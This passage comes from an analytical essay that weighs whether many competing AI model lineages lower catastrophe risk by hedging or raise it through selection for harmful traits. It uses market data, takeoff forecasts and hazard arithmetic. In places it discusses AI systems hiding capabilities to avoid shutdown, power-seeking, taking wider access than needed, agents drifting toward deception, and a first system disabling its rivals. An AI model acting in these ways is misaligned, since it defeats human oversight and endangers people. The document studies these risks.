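A comparison of two companies leaves out Google, Meta, xAI and all the Chinese developers. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of what companies spent on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Those shares give an effective number of about 3.5. Menlo's estimates for 2023 were 12% for Anthropic and 50% for OpenAI, which implies that the natural log of the ratio of Anthropic's share to OpenAI's rose by 0.23 per three months over two years. These estimates cover only business customers and come from a firm that profits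 if Anthropic does well.

Revenue is also a poor guide to how many people use a model. ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, who make up 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users. Anthropic depends far more on a few large buyers. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. If a shared flaw disabled every OpenAI model, more people would probably notice than if the same happened to Anthropic's models, even though Anthropic earns more.

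The two effects call for different measures of share. Selection depends on who can pay to train the next generation of models, and investors divide their money more evenly than customers do. Anthropic's listing in November valued it at about $1.5 trillion, counting stock options and similar claims, and OpenAI's latest funding round valued it at $1.25 trillion. The hedge depends on which models do work that society cannot do without, such as running hospital systems, and no published revenue figure separates that work from the rest.

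### A company's advantage and a trait's advantage

The advantage of 0.38 is for a whole company, so it may partly reflect things other than the character of its models. Customers may have preferred Anthropic for its coding tool, Claude Code, which Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion* names as a main source of the company's growth. They may also have chosen Anthropic because it was easy to buy from. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude through their customers' existing cloud accounts, and these sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

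An inherited trait that accounted for a tenth of the 0.38 would, by itself, need about 100 generations to spread from 2% to 50% of systems, or 25 years in the running example. But a trait found in all of the winning company's models and in no others would spread as fast as those models did, whatever customers thought of it. Biologists call this hitchhiking, after genes that become common because they are close to a useful one. A trait confined to the third of the five lineages in the earlier example would fall from 20% of the market to 1.6% after twenty generations, even though the trait did that lineage no harm.

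With two companies, we cannot tell whether a trait wins customers or spreads only because a successful model happens to have it. Finding out would take many lineages, some with the trait and some without, at comparable prices and with comparable sales forces. Since the market has only a few leading lineages, this evidence may never exist for the most capable models.

### Turnover at the top

The table of five lineages assumes that the best one stays best. The research institute Epoch AI counted 17 changes of leader in AI capabilities between February 2024 and June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, a little over half of a three-month generation.

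If advantages keep changing hands, the log odds move back and forth. Suppose two lineages start equal and a coin toss decides which one gains 0.4 in log odds each generation. After twenty generations the typical gap is 0.4 × √20, or about 1.8, which gives the luckier lineage 86% of the market and leaves an effective number of 1.3 lineages. If the same lineage had won every time, the gap would be 8 and its rival would have 0.03%. Turnover greatly slows concentration but does not prevent it, because chance alone can eventually give one lineage nearly the whole market.

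A lead on tests only sometimes brings customers. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September and then stalled, and the people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal largely blamed the weak reception of GPT-6.2. But revenue had been flat since the end of September and GPT-6.2 didn't come out until 17 November, so its reception can explain only the last part of the stall.

Customers can react this quickly because little ties them to a supplier. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that they can leave at any time and that most pay only for what they use. Easy switching helps preserve diversity by stopping a leader from locking customers in, but it also lets a better model take over faster, so s is higher while switching stays easy.

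Many customers also use several models at once. In a 2025 survey of 100 chief information officers by Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in AI companies, 37% said their companies used five or more. This keeps smaller lineages in business, but it protects against the failure of one model only where another can do the same job. A company that uses one model to write software and another to answer letters has no backup for either task.

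### Lineages that survive without winning

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, which is one generation in the running example. Even if that lag stays constant, customers who always want the best model will choose a closed one, so copying the leaders would not by itself preserve the open models' share. Open models survive because some customers care more about price, privacy or control. Users can also keep running them after the developer goes bankrupt, which makes them the closest thing in this market to a dormant seed. They are a weaker reserve than their number suggests, because developers distil some of them from leading closed models, which can pass on the closed models' weaknesses.

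National programmes protect some lineages from the market. A research institute funded by the government of Abu Dhabi develops the Falcon models, and Swiss public universities trained the Apertus model from scratch and released it in 2025. Governments pay for such models partly to avoid depending on foreign companies, so a model can survive even if few customers choose it. This variety adds little to selection because the programmes neither expand much when they succeed nor close when they fail. It could be valuable in a sudden catastrophe, but only if the models are good enough to take over important work and were trained separately enough to survive it.

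Investors protect the runners-up among the large companies. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter and says it ended the quarter with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet. At that rate of loss, the money would last about three years, or twelve model generations.

However, the companies' spending commitments make a sudden exit more likely. OpenAI has agreed to spend about $750 billion on computing by the end of the decade. Anthropic disclosed total commitments of about $900 billion, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, almost exactly its run rate at the start of that period. In the selection formula, a losing lineage shrinks gradually and never disappears, but a company that owes such sums and loses customers could fail within months, and the effective number of lineages would then drop all at once.

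### Whether one company will win

The market will tend toward one winner if a lineage's growth advantage rises with its market share, and toward a lasting mixture if the advantage falls as its share grows. Economists have made arguments for both possibilities.

The main argument for expecting a single winner is scale. Training a leading model costs billions of dollars however many people use it, so a company with more customers spends less on training per customer and can charge less or train a better successor. Economists call an industry a natural monopoly when one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argued in 2024 that the market for leading AI models has some features of a natural monopoly.

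Anthropic's accounts support this up to a point. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, the company earned $1.16 billion in revenue in the first half of 2025 and spent $2.33 billion on computing and infrastructure, or about 50 cents of revenue per dollar spent. A year later it earned about $1.80 per dollar, but in the third quarter of 2026 it earned $1.70, so the gains from scale had at least paused. Serving customers takes a lot of computing, especially when AI agents work for hours on one task, and a company whose costs rise with every customer is less of a natural monopoly than one that sells copies of finished software.

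Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how a market can settle on one technology by accident. If each new user makes a product more attractive to the next, a small early lead grows until the rival disappears, even if the rival was better. AI companies could benefit from a similar effect, because users bring in revenue and records of real tasks to train on. But at the end of 2025 OpenAI had more than twice Anthropic's revenue and lost the lead to it within months, which is evidence against a strong version of this effect.

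John Sutton found in 1991 that in industries where firms compete by spending ever more on quality, a bigger market does not make room for more firms, because the leaders respond by spending more. Such a market can keep a few large companies rather than narrowing to one. If the same holds for AI, the effective number of lineages might stay at two to four for a long time, which would preserve most of the protection against sudden catastrophe and leave selection some variation to act on.

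Some forces also weaken a leader as it grows. Large buyers dislike depending on one supplier, regulators watch dominant firms more closely, and rivals can copy a successful method or cut their prices. Suppose a lineage's growth advantage is 0.3 when it is tiny and falls by 0.05 for every ten percentage points of market share it gains. The advantage reaches zero at 60%, and the share settles there. Cloud providers can both slow and speed concentration. They gain from offering several companies' models, but Anthropic's prospectus warns that they could favour their own.

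The strongest case for a single winner assumes that AI systems will do much of the work of improving AI. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. The first company to achieve it could use its lead to increase that lead, so its growth advantage would keep rising without help from customers. How large that advantage could become depends on how much AI systems speed up research and how long rivals take to copy the method. DeepSeek took a little over four months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model. In that time, a company whose research had sped up tenfold would get about three years ahead, measured at the old pace of research.

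## How takeoff speed changes the number of generations

Faster research would help a leading company pull away from its rivals and would also shorten takeoff. A shorter takeoff leaves fewer model generations in which competition can change the population of models, unless developers also replace their models faster.

### The dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how suddenly advanced AI would transform the world. Hanson expected decades of gradual change, as in the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. Yudkowsky expected the transformation to take between a few hours and a few years. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how another AI safety researcher, Paul Christiano, took up the gradualist side in 2018 and later debated Yudkowsky.

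Christiano expected a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, so even a slow takeoff would mean growth about six times faster than today's. He put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

His main reason was that inventions have weaker precursors. Anyone who can build an impressive machine today could probably have built a slightly worse but still useful one a little earlier. Chess programs, ships and computers all improved this way. Yudkowsky pointed to inventions that did not, such as the nuclear bomb and the first aeroplane that could fly. He also cited human evolution. The steps from monkey to chimpanzee and from chimpanzee to human each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to mathematics and rockets.

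Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so large gains went unused until humans stumbled on them. AI companies look for usefulness directly and would take such gains as soon as they appeared. This answers the chimpanzee example well, but not Yudkowsky's other argument, that AI systems will eventually do the research themselves. Yudkowsky saw no reason for progress to keep its old pace if minds a million times faster than ours designed computer chips. Christiano expected systems that were mediocre at improving AI to come before great ones, which would spread the acceleration over several steps.

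Yudkowsky also thought that a smooth rise in ability could look sudden from outside. Regulators could keep early products off the market, and a system that expected people to switch it off could hide what it could do. Customers would then have little chance to react to a dangerous trait before it mattered.

Takeoff speed also affects how many lineages take part. In a slow takeoff, many companies and governments compete throughout, while in a fast one, whoever builds the first system may control the outcome alone. Competition over several years gives companies more time to undercut one another on safety. It also makes small accidents more likely to happen before large ones, and the small ones may frighten customers and regulators into acting.

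### Davidson's estimate of three years

In 2023, Tom Davidson, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how many years takeoff would last. He measured it from when AI could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to when it could do all of them. His median estimate was about three years. He expected AI to far surpass human professionals one to twelve months after that. This last stage is closest to takeoff as defined here, because the three years before it include a long period in which AI is still below human level.

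The estimate is based on effective compute, the computing power used in training adjusted for better algorithms. Davidson guessed that the later system would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as the earlier one, with a plausible range from 10 to a billion times. Two feedback loops help developers reach that amount. Impressive products attract investment, which pays for larger training runs, and AI systems take over more of the research.

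An example in Astral Codex Ten's review of the model shows why the research loop could be so strong. If 20,000 researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, a doubling costs 40,000 researcher-years. Suppose that it becomes a hundred times harder by the time AI matches human researchers, so that it costs 4 million. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, and a tenth of the computers used for training could run about 100 million copies. They would finish the next doubling in about a month. (Simple division gives two weeks.)

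The copies would still have to wait for large training runs, which take months, and for new chips, which need factories. Davidson's model includes such bottlenecks. To make the acceleration disappear, the reviewer had to set either these or the difficulty of dividing research among many workers to extreme values, but a preset of generally cautious assumptions also removed it. The three-year figure is rough because most of the model's 16 main and 50 lesser parameters are guesses. Davidson expected AI to do much of AI research only around 2040, which now looks late.

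### Takeoff length divided by generation length

If takeoff lasts T months and each generation lasts g months, T/g generations fit into it. The selection formula then gives the share x of a trait at the end:

logit x(T) = logit x(0) + s·T/g

A twelve-month takeoff contains four generations if each lasts three months, and 52 if each lasts one week. With a growth advantage of s = 0.2, a trait that starts at 2% reaches 4.3% after four generations and more than 99% after 52. Both generation lengths are assumptions for illustration.

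| Length of takeoff | Share with three-month generations | Share with one-month generations | Share with one-week generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 2.4% | 3.6% | 22% |
| One year | 4.3% | 18% | 99.9% |
| Three years | 18% | 96% | nearly 100% |

Suppose that takeoff packs ten years of progress, at the old pace, into one year. Those ten years would have held 40 generations. If capability improves a times faster than before and developers replace models b times faster, the number of generations in the takeoff is:

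40 × b/a

Here capability grows ten times faster (a = 10). If developers replace models no faster than before (b = 1), there are four generations. If they replace them three times faster, there are twelve, and the trait reaches 18%. If they replace them ten times faster, each generation lasts about nine days, all 40 still occur, and the trait reaches 98%. A fast takeoff therefore favours the hedging view only if model turnover speeds up less than capability growth does.

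Training time is the best reason to expect turnover to fall behind. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) lists it among the possible limits on self-accelerating research. But developers can change a model's behaviour without a full training run, by fine-tuning it or giving it new instructions and tools, and these changes can also pass from one version to the next. The blogger therandomarchivist writes in *2027* that Alphabet's chief executive told investors in October 2026 that AI was already speeding up both training and releases at Google.

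Slow turnover also creates a problem for the hedging view. If models improve ten times faster but developers replace them at the old rate, each new model will improve on the last by ten times as much as before. Tests designed around the previous model would be a poorer guide to the next one, so the chance p that any one lineage fails would probably rise.

The one-week column in the table also depends on the assumption that a week of competition has as much effect as three months. At s = 0.2 per week, systems with the trait would grow about 33,000 times as much as the rest over a year. Hospitals and banks change suppliers far more slowly than that. If the advantage stays at the running example's 0.8 per year, the trait reaches 4.3% after a year however short the generations are. A fast takeoff would thus shift selection from the market to the developers' own test suites, because automated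 tests can select within a week and customers can't.

### When a fast takeoff leaves one system

A takeoff may also end with a single system, in which case there is no competition among lineages and no hedge. Philosophers call the question of whether one or several advanced AI systems will shape the future the polarity problem. One way to analyse it, the lag-attack-defence model, assumes that the first strategic, power-seeking system will try to permanently disable any rival. The outcome depends on how long it needs to prepare the attack, how far behind the next system is, and how long that system needs to prepare a defence. One system remains if:

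attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose an attack takes ten days to prepare and a defence takes five. If the next system is two months behind, the leader wins easily. If it is three days behind, its defence is ready on day eight, before the attack, and both survive. In one example given for the model, the lag is probably months and the attack and defence times are days, which makes the chance of a single survivor at least 92%.

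The length of takeoff cancels out of the inequality because both systems are assumed to take equally long to get through it, so only the head start matters. This result also assumes that attack and defence times are fixed. Both assumptions become less plausible when research accelerates, because the leader reaches the faster growth first.

By a rough calculation, if software efficiency doubles every year, the leader's software is about 19% more efficient than that of a rival three months behind. If it doubles every month, the leader's software is eight times as efficient. A fast takeoff can thus turn a modest lag, such as the one between open and closed models, into a gap that no defence could close. Diversity survives a fast takeoff only if lags shrink by about the same factor as growth speeds up.

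More elaborate versions of the model give less bleak results. A system that does not know whether it is ahead, or that faces many rivals, has more reason to defend itself and less to attack, since it must defeat every rival to win and any of them might strike first. More developers also fill the gaps between leaders and followers, which shortens the lag. So diversity before takeoff makes diversity afterwards more likely. But the philosophers concede that more developers would make it harder to agree not to build such systems at all, and that varied systems might be harder to align with a single method.

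They think several surviving systems would probably be safer for people than one. If each has a 10% chance of sharing human values, a large population will include some that do, whereas a single survivor has only a 10% chance. A critic objected that exactly one friendly system in ten is unlikely, because alignment will tend to succeed or fail for all of them together. Under the shared-failure formula, the chance that at least one of ten systems is aligned is 65% if they are independent, 32% if ρ = 0.6, and 10% if ρ = 1. A single aligned system would also have to be strong enough to protect people, and people could be hurt in a long conflict between the others.

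### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

How soon this matters depends on how much AI already accelerates research. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites two company claims. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 AI systems did 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. These claims are about who does the work, not how much faster it gets done.

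The best evidence on speed comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about fifteen employees. The report estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

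Some of METR's own checks gave weaker results. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including all developers' models gave 1.4. One explanation METR offers for the lower figure is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

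Outsiders cannot verify the estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But METR has been skeptical of some of the company's evidence. In May, METR (2026) rejected Anthropic's earlier case on automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with loosely framed questions. In the November assessment, METR again gave little weight to employees' answers, which put their productivity with the newest internal model at about twelve times normal.

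Anthropic's own estimates had stayed below a doubling, rising from at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.7 in the documentation for Haiku 5.5. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that the figure reached 1.9 only when the newest unreleased models were included. Someone looking only at public models could reasonably have concluded that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI speeds up the work. He also noted METR's finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

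Sceptics such as the technology writer Ramez Naam rely on different data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show it completing much shorter tasks than benchmarks suggest. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems finish 80% of the time also grew much more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts implied. These findings and METR's could both be true, because METR measured progress on tasks with clear answers, whereas Naam is concerned with research work where the goal may be unclear.

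Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress requires more research spending than the last. They concluded that new ideas are probably getting harder to find, which is a reason to expect the acceleration to fade. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and has little confidence in that conclusion.

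### Forecasts for 2027

In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence in one year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the takeoff would last about eighteen months, from late 2027 to mid-2029. With three-month generations, a trait with s = 0.2 would grow from 2% to 4.3% over the four generations of the original scenario, and to about 6% over the six generations of the slower one.

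The group's forecasts have since changed considerably. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's expected date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's August forecast changed little. Then, five days after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean a system so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it.

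They took METR's figures to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times faster than in the past. Their model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November, even with its most aggressive forecaster's settings. When they kept only the simulations that matched the acceleration, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. A result this unlikely under the model may mean that the model is wrong, but the measurement may also be wrong, and they call it the biggest single influence on their new forecast.

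Other people shortened their forecasts that month. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, now expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI automates AI research. This is compatible with gradualism, since Davidson's gradual takeoff was also fast. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects automated research to compress a great deal of progress into one year and expects superintelligence by 2030. thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thinks some people are overreacting. Patel and the AI Futures Project both cite METR's assessment, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had relied on separate sources.

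Selection depends much less on when takeoff starts than on how long it lasts and how often new models replace old ones during it. Forecasters say a lot about when it will start, something about how long it will last, and almost nothing about how often models will be replaced.

### Models that are never released

Some of that turnover is not public. METR learned of three recent Anthropic models that the company had not released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Training finished on one in July, another in August or September, and the last in September or October, about five weeks apart on average. Public release dates, which put OpenAI's main models about three months apart, don't include models like these.

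Whether the three models count as generations depends on whether they compete and what each passes on. Anthropic's staff use the company's internal models, so the models can compete for use. But five weeks is a short time to train a successor on the results, and some of the three may share a parent. If all three counted, there would be about ten generations a year instead of four, and in a year a trait with s = 0.2 would grow from 2% to about 14% among the models in use at the company.

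The developer's researchers select among internal models using benchmark scores, safety tests and their colleagues' experience. They know more than most customers and can inspect a model's records, so they are more likely to notice a power-seeking habit. But they also benefit from a model that gets more done, and a team that rates models by productivity would favour one that saves its users time by taking wider access than it needs. Internal models also have no customers who could leave after a scandal, so that check on power-seeking is missing unless staff or an outside evaluator replaces it.

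AI systems may do more of the selecting over time. A company that gives models more of its research will also give them some of the testing, and Kim and colleagues found that a model grading other models overlooks mistakes that it also makes. An inherited flaw could pass such a test in every generation. thezvi expects that the products of fully automated research would probably become more misaligned over successive development cycles. No experiment has yet followed a commercial line through enough internal generations to test this.

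Unreleased generations have mixed effects on diversity between companies. Rivals cannot distil a model that they cannot query, so secrecy removes one way that companies' models come to share weaknesses, and lineages could grow more independent. Public training data and similar benchmarks would still make them more alike. Secrecy also keeps followers behind, so the reserve lineages would be less able to help even if they were more independent. McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions partly by arguing that the details could help others go faster, and a longer lag makes it more likely that a single system gets far enough ahead to defeat the rest.

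Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and maybe the weights too. Theft would shorten China's lag and give its government a comparable system. But a system running on stolen weights would have the same flaws as the original, so it would add a competitor without adding an independent lineage.

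## Calculating which effect is larger

We can compare the hedging effect and the selection effect by expressing both as a hazard, the chance per year that a catastrophe happens given that it hasn't happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and if the total hazard is H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives the example of a hazard of 1% a month, which adds up to 0.12 over a year, or about an 11% chance of catastrophe.

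### The break-even horizon

Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous shock strikes every two years on average and that any one lineage fails in 10% of shocks. With one lineage, the hazard is 5% a year. With five lineages and a shared-failure fraction of 0.6, all of them fail in 6% of shocks, so the hazard is 3% a year. Diversity therefore lowers the hazard by a = 2 percentage points a year from the start.

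The harm from diversity comes later. Suppose that 2% of the systems in the diverse market have a power-seeking trait, and that the trait adds no danger until half of all systems have it. With three-month generations, it reaches half after the selection time t*, which is 4.9 years at s = 0.2 and 1.9 years at s = 0.5. From then on, the trait raises the annual hazard by b = 10 percentage points. Assume for now that a lone lineage never acquires the trait.

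Over a dangerous period of T years, diversity saves aT in total hazard. If T is longer than t*, it also adds b(T − t*). The two are equal when:

aT = b(T − t*)

Solving for T gives the break-even horizon:

T* = t* · b/(b − a)

At s = 0.2, diversity has reduced cumulative hazard by 9.7 points by the time the trait reaches half of all systems. After that, diversity increases hazard by a net 8 points a year (10 added minus 2 still prevented). This cancels the earlier reduction about 1.2 years later, so T* is 6.1 years. At s = 0.5, T* is 2.4 years. If b is no larger than a, diversity always reduces cumulative hazard.

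At s = 0.2, the probability that a danger lasting three years leads to catastrophe is 14% with one lineage and 9% with five. If the danger lasts ten years, the probabilities are 39% and 56%.

The value of b is a guess. For comparison, Gan reports that the AI Futures Project gives 1% a month per company, or roughly 12% a year, as an example of a risk limit. The group itself estimates a 75% chance of catastrophe over an 18-month takeoff at full speed, or a hazard rate of about 92% a year. But T* depends only on t* and the ratio of a to b, so the horizon would be the same if both hazards were five times larger.

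### Changing one input at a time

| Input changed | t* at s = 0.2 | T* at s = 0.2 | t* at s = 0.5 | T* at s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 years | 6.1 years | 1.9 years | 2.4 years |
| ρ = 0.9 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| ρ = 0.4 | 4.9 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| b = 5% | 4.9 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| b = 1%, below a | 4.9 | none | 1.9 | none |
| One-month generations | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Trait starts at 0.1% | 8.6 | 10.8 | 3.5 | 4.3 |

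The selection time t* usually has the largest effect on the break-even horizon T*. T* is never shorter than t*, and it is at most twice t* if b is at least twice a. Changing ρ from 0.4 to 0.9, which covers most of the plausible range, changes T* by less than two years at s = 0.2. Generation length and the growth advantage change it by a factor of two or three. The estimate of b matters a great deal only when b is close to a. For example, T* is 14.6 years at s = 0.2 if b is 3%.

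The row with one-month generations applies only if customers also switch faster. Otherwise t* stays as in the first row.

The high value of ρ represents a world in which every company relies on the same safety methods. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether alignment techniques fail in the same ways, and recommends more research on techniques whose failures are least correlated with those of the leading ones. It considers only a sample of techniques, so it can't supply a value for ρ.

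The low value comes from exam questions. Kim and colleagues report three averages for pairs of models from different companies in their smaller collection. The two models gave the same answer to 69% of all questions, to 24% of the questions that at least one of them missed, and to 60% of the questions that both missed. These averages imply that an average model missed about 29% of the questions and that the correlation between two models' failures was about 0.4. This estimate is rough because it combines averages taken over many pairs, but it is closer to the definition of ρ than the 60% figure.

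The calculation also assumes that the extra danger begins all at once. If the hazard instead grows in proportion to the trait's share, up to 10% a year when every system has it, T* falls to about 5.3 years at s = 0.2 and 2.1 years at s = 0.5. This is because the danger starts before the trait reaches half of all systems, and the early harm outweighs the effect of the slower build-up afterwards.

The comparison also depends on whether shocks arrive at a steady rate. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) explains the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks, such as asteroid strikes, which accumulate for as long as we remain vulnerable, and step risks, which spike around a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. If the sudden catastrophe is a step risk, diversity saves 4 points only once, however long the period lasts. The break-even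 horizon is then t* + 4/10, which is 5.3 years at s = 0.2 and 2.3 years at s = 0.5.

All of these variations keep s between 0.2 and 0.5, but real selection could be far slower. Lo and Zhao simulated AI populations after humans stop restricting which systems may reproduce. In three cases, populations took a median of 600 to 2,200 AI generations to come close to the behavior that selection favors, or 150 to 550 years at three months per generation. The selection effect would hardly matter on that timescale, although their model concerns how much AI systems help humans, not how they compete for customers.

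### How long the danger lasts

Whether diversity helps depends on whether the dangerous period lasts longer than T*. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) provides one estimate of that period's length. It models three companies racing through takeoff in 18 months, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project's scenario. A shared limit on how much computing power each company may use for research would stretch takeoff to 69 months.

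An 18-month period is shorter than T* at both growth advantages, so diversity helps. A 69-month period (5.75 years) is slightly shorter than T* at s = 0.2 (6.1 years) but much longer than T* at s = 0.5 (2.4 years). Slowing development could therefore cause diversity to increase risk instead of reducing it.

In Gan's model, the common rule cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%, which lowers total hazard by 1.34. At s = 0.5, the selection effect adds 0.38 over the longer period. The two numbers come from different models and neither is an estimate of real risk, but the reduction is about 3.5 times the increase, so the selection effect isn't a good argument against slowing down.

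The model assumes that the danger ends when takeoff does, for example because a very capable AI still under human control could help align its successors. If the danger continues after takeoff, T has no obvious end, and almost any positive s eventually makes diversity harmful, provided b stays above a.

Diversity can also change how dangerous the period is. In Gan's model, each company races harder when there are more competitors, because it gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger it creates. Total risk rises with the number of companies in the calibrated cases. If new lineages come from new competitors, that extra risk should be subtracted from *a*. It does not apply if one company maintains two independent lineages, which would be expensive but would provide some of the same protection.

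### When diversity saves less, or nothing

The savings shrink as the market concentrates. In the earlier example of five lineages with growth advantages from 0 to 0.4, if we put their effective number into the shared-failure formula, a stays close to 2% for the first two and a half years and falls to about 1% after five. The break-even horizon at s = 0.2 shortens only from 6.1 to about 5.8 years, because most of the savings come early.

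Concentration can happen faster than that. In the simulated market run by Pilgrim and colleagues, an average of 5.1 of the 20 founding lineages survived to the last round when customers paid for accuracy, but only 1.3 when they paid for short answers. Chance alone reduced the number to 6.7 when there was no competition. Stronger selection therefore brings the harms of diversity sooner and also reduces its benefits.

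If a single failure is enough to cause the catastrophe, *a* is negative. At least one of five lineages fails in 22% of shocks, compared with 10% for a single lineage. Diversity therefore adds about 6 percentage points of hazard a year from the first day and never helps.

Real shocks are presumably a mixture of two kinds. Diversity saves 4 points on shocks that are catastrophic only if every lineage fails, but loses about 12 on those that are catastrophic if any lineage fails. The net saving disappears if more than about one shock in four is of the second kind. I think this fraction is one of the most important unknowns in the calculation.

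*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) gives two reasons to think single failures matter. A very small failure rate still produces many failures when people use a system millions of times, and a system that can copy itself could spread one failure to many others. But heavy use is as much of a problem for a lone lineage. If each lineage is 90% likely to fail at some point, the chance that at least one fails is 90% with one lineage and 94% with five, so the number of lineages makes little difference to that chance.

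The mixture is also a reason not to use one calculation for every danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against combining misaligned systems, malicious users, failing organisations and competitive deployment into "one universal risk equation", because they may have different causes and need different safeguards. The break-even formula can be applied to each danger separately. The result might be that many lineages should run power grids, where a working system can take over from a broken one, but very few should be capable of designing pathogens.

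### When a lone lineage changes too

The calculation has so far assumed that a lone lineage never becomes power-seeking. Because b includes only the danger that diversity adds, this assumption makes b as large as possible. If a lone lineage would acquire part of the same danger, b is smaller. At b = 5%, for example, T* at s = 0.2 rises to 8.1 years.

This could happen through inherited learning, as in Lo and Zhao's model, or through a developer's repeated use of a flawed test, as in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*.

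*The Selfish Machine* mentions, but does not evaluate, the argument from instrumental convergence. Power, resources and self-preservation are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system might pursue them even without selection. If the argument is right, power-seeking depends on how capable a system is and how coherently it pursues goals, so a lone lineage would develop it at about the same time as a diverse market.

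*Evolving Deception* (Ying et al., 2026) gives some evidence of change within a line. In its bidding experiment, which covered 50 scenarios and six language-model agents, the agents drifted toward deception even where honest strategies could still succeed. But they were competing for contracts, and an agent with no rivals might have had less reason to deceive.

Suppose a lone lineage also becomes as dangerous as the diverse market, but later, after t₁ years. Diversity then adds the hazard b only between t* and t₁, and afterwards it again lowers the total hazard by a each year. Diversity compares worst at t₁, when it has removed a·t₁ of hazard and added b(t₁ − t*), so it is behind only if t₁ is later than T*.

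At s = 0.2, if a lone lineage would turn dangerous in less than 6.1 years, diversity is never worse, however long the period lasts. If the lone lineage would turn dangerous after eight years, diversity is worse for periods between 6.1 and about 15.7 years, and better for longer ones. Diversity is therefore worse only if the danger lasts longer than T* and a lone lineage would stay safe for longer than T*. The second condition is a fairly strong claim about the company that builds the lineage.

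### When selection favours safe traits

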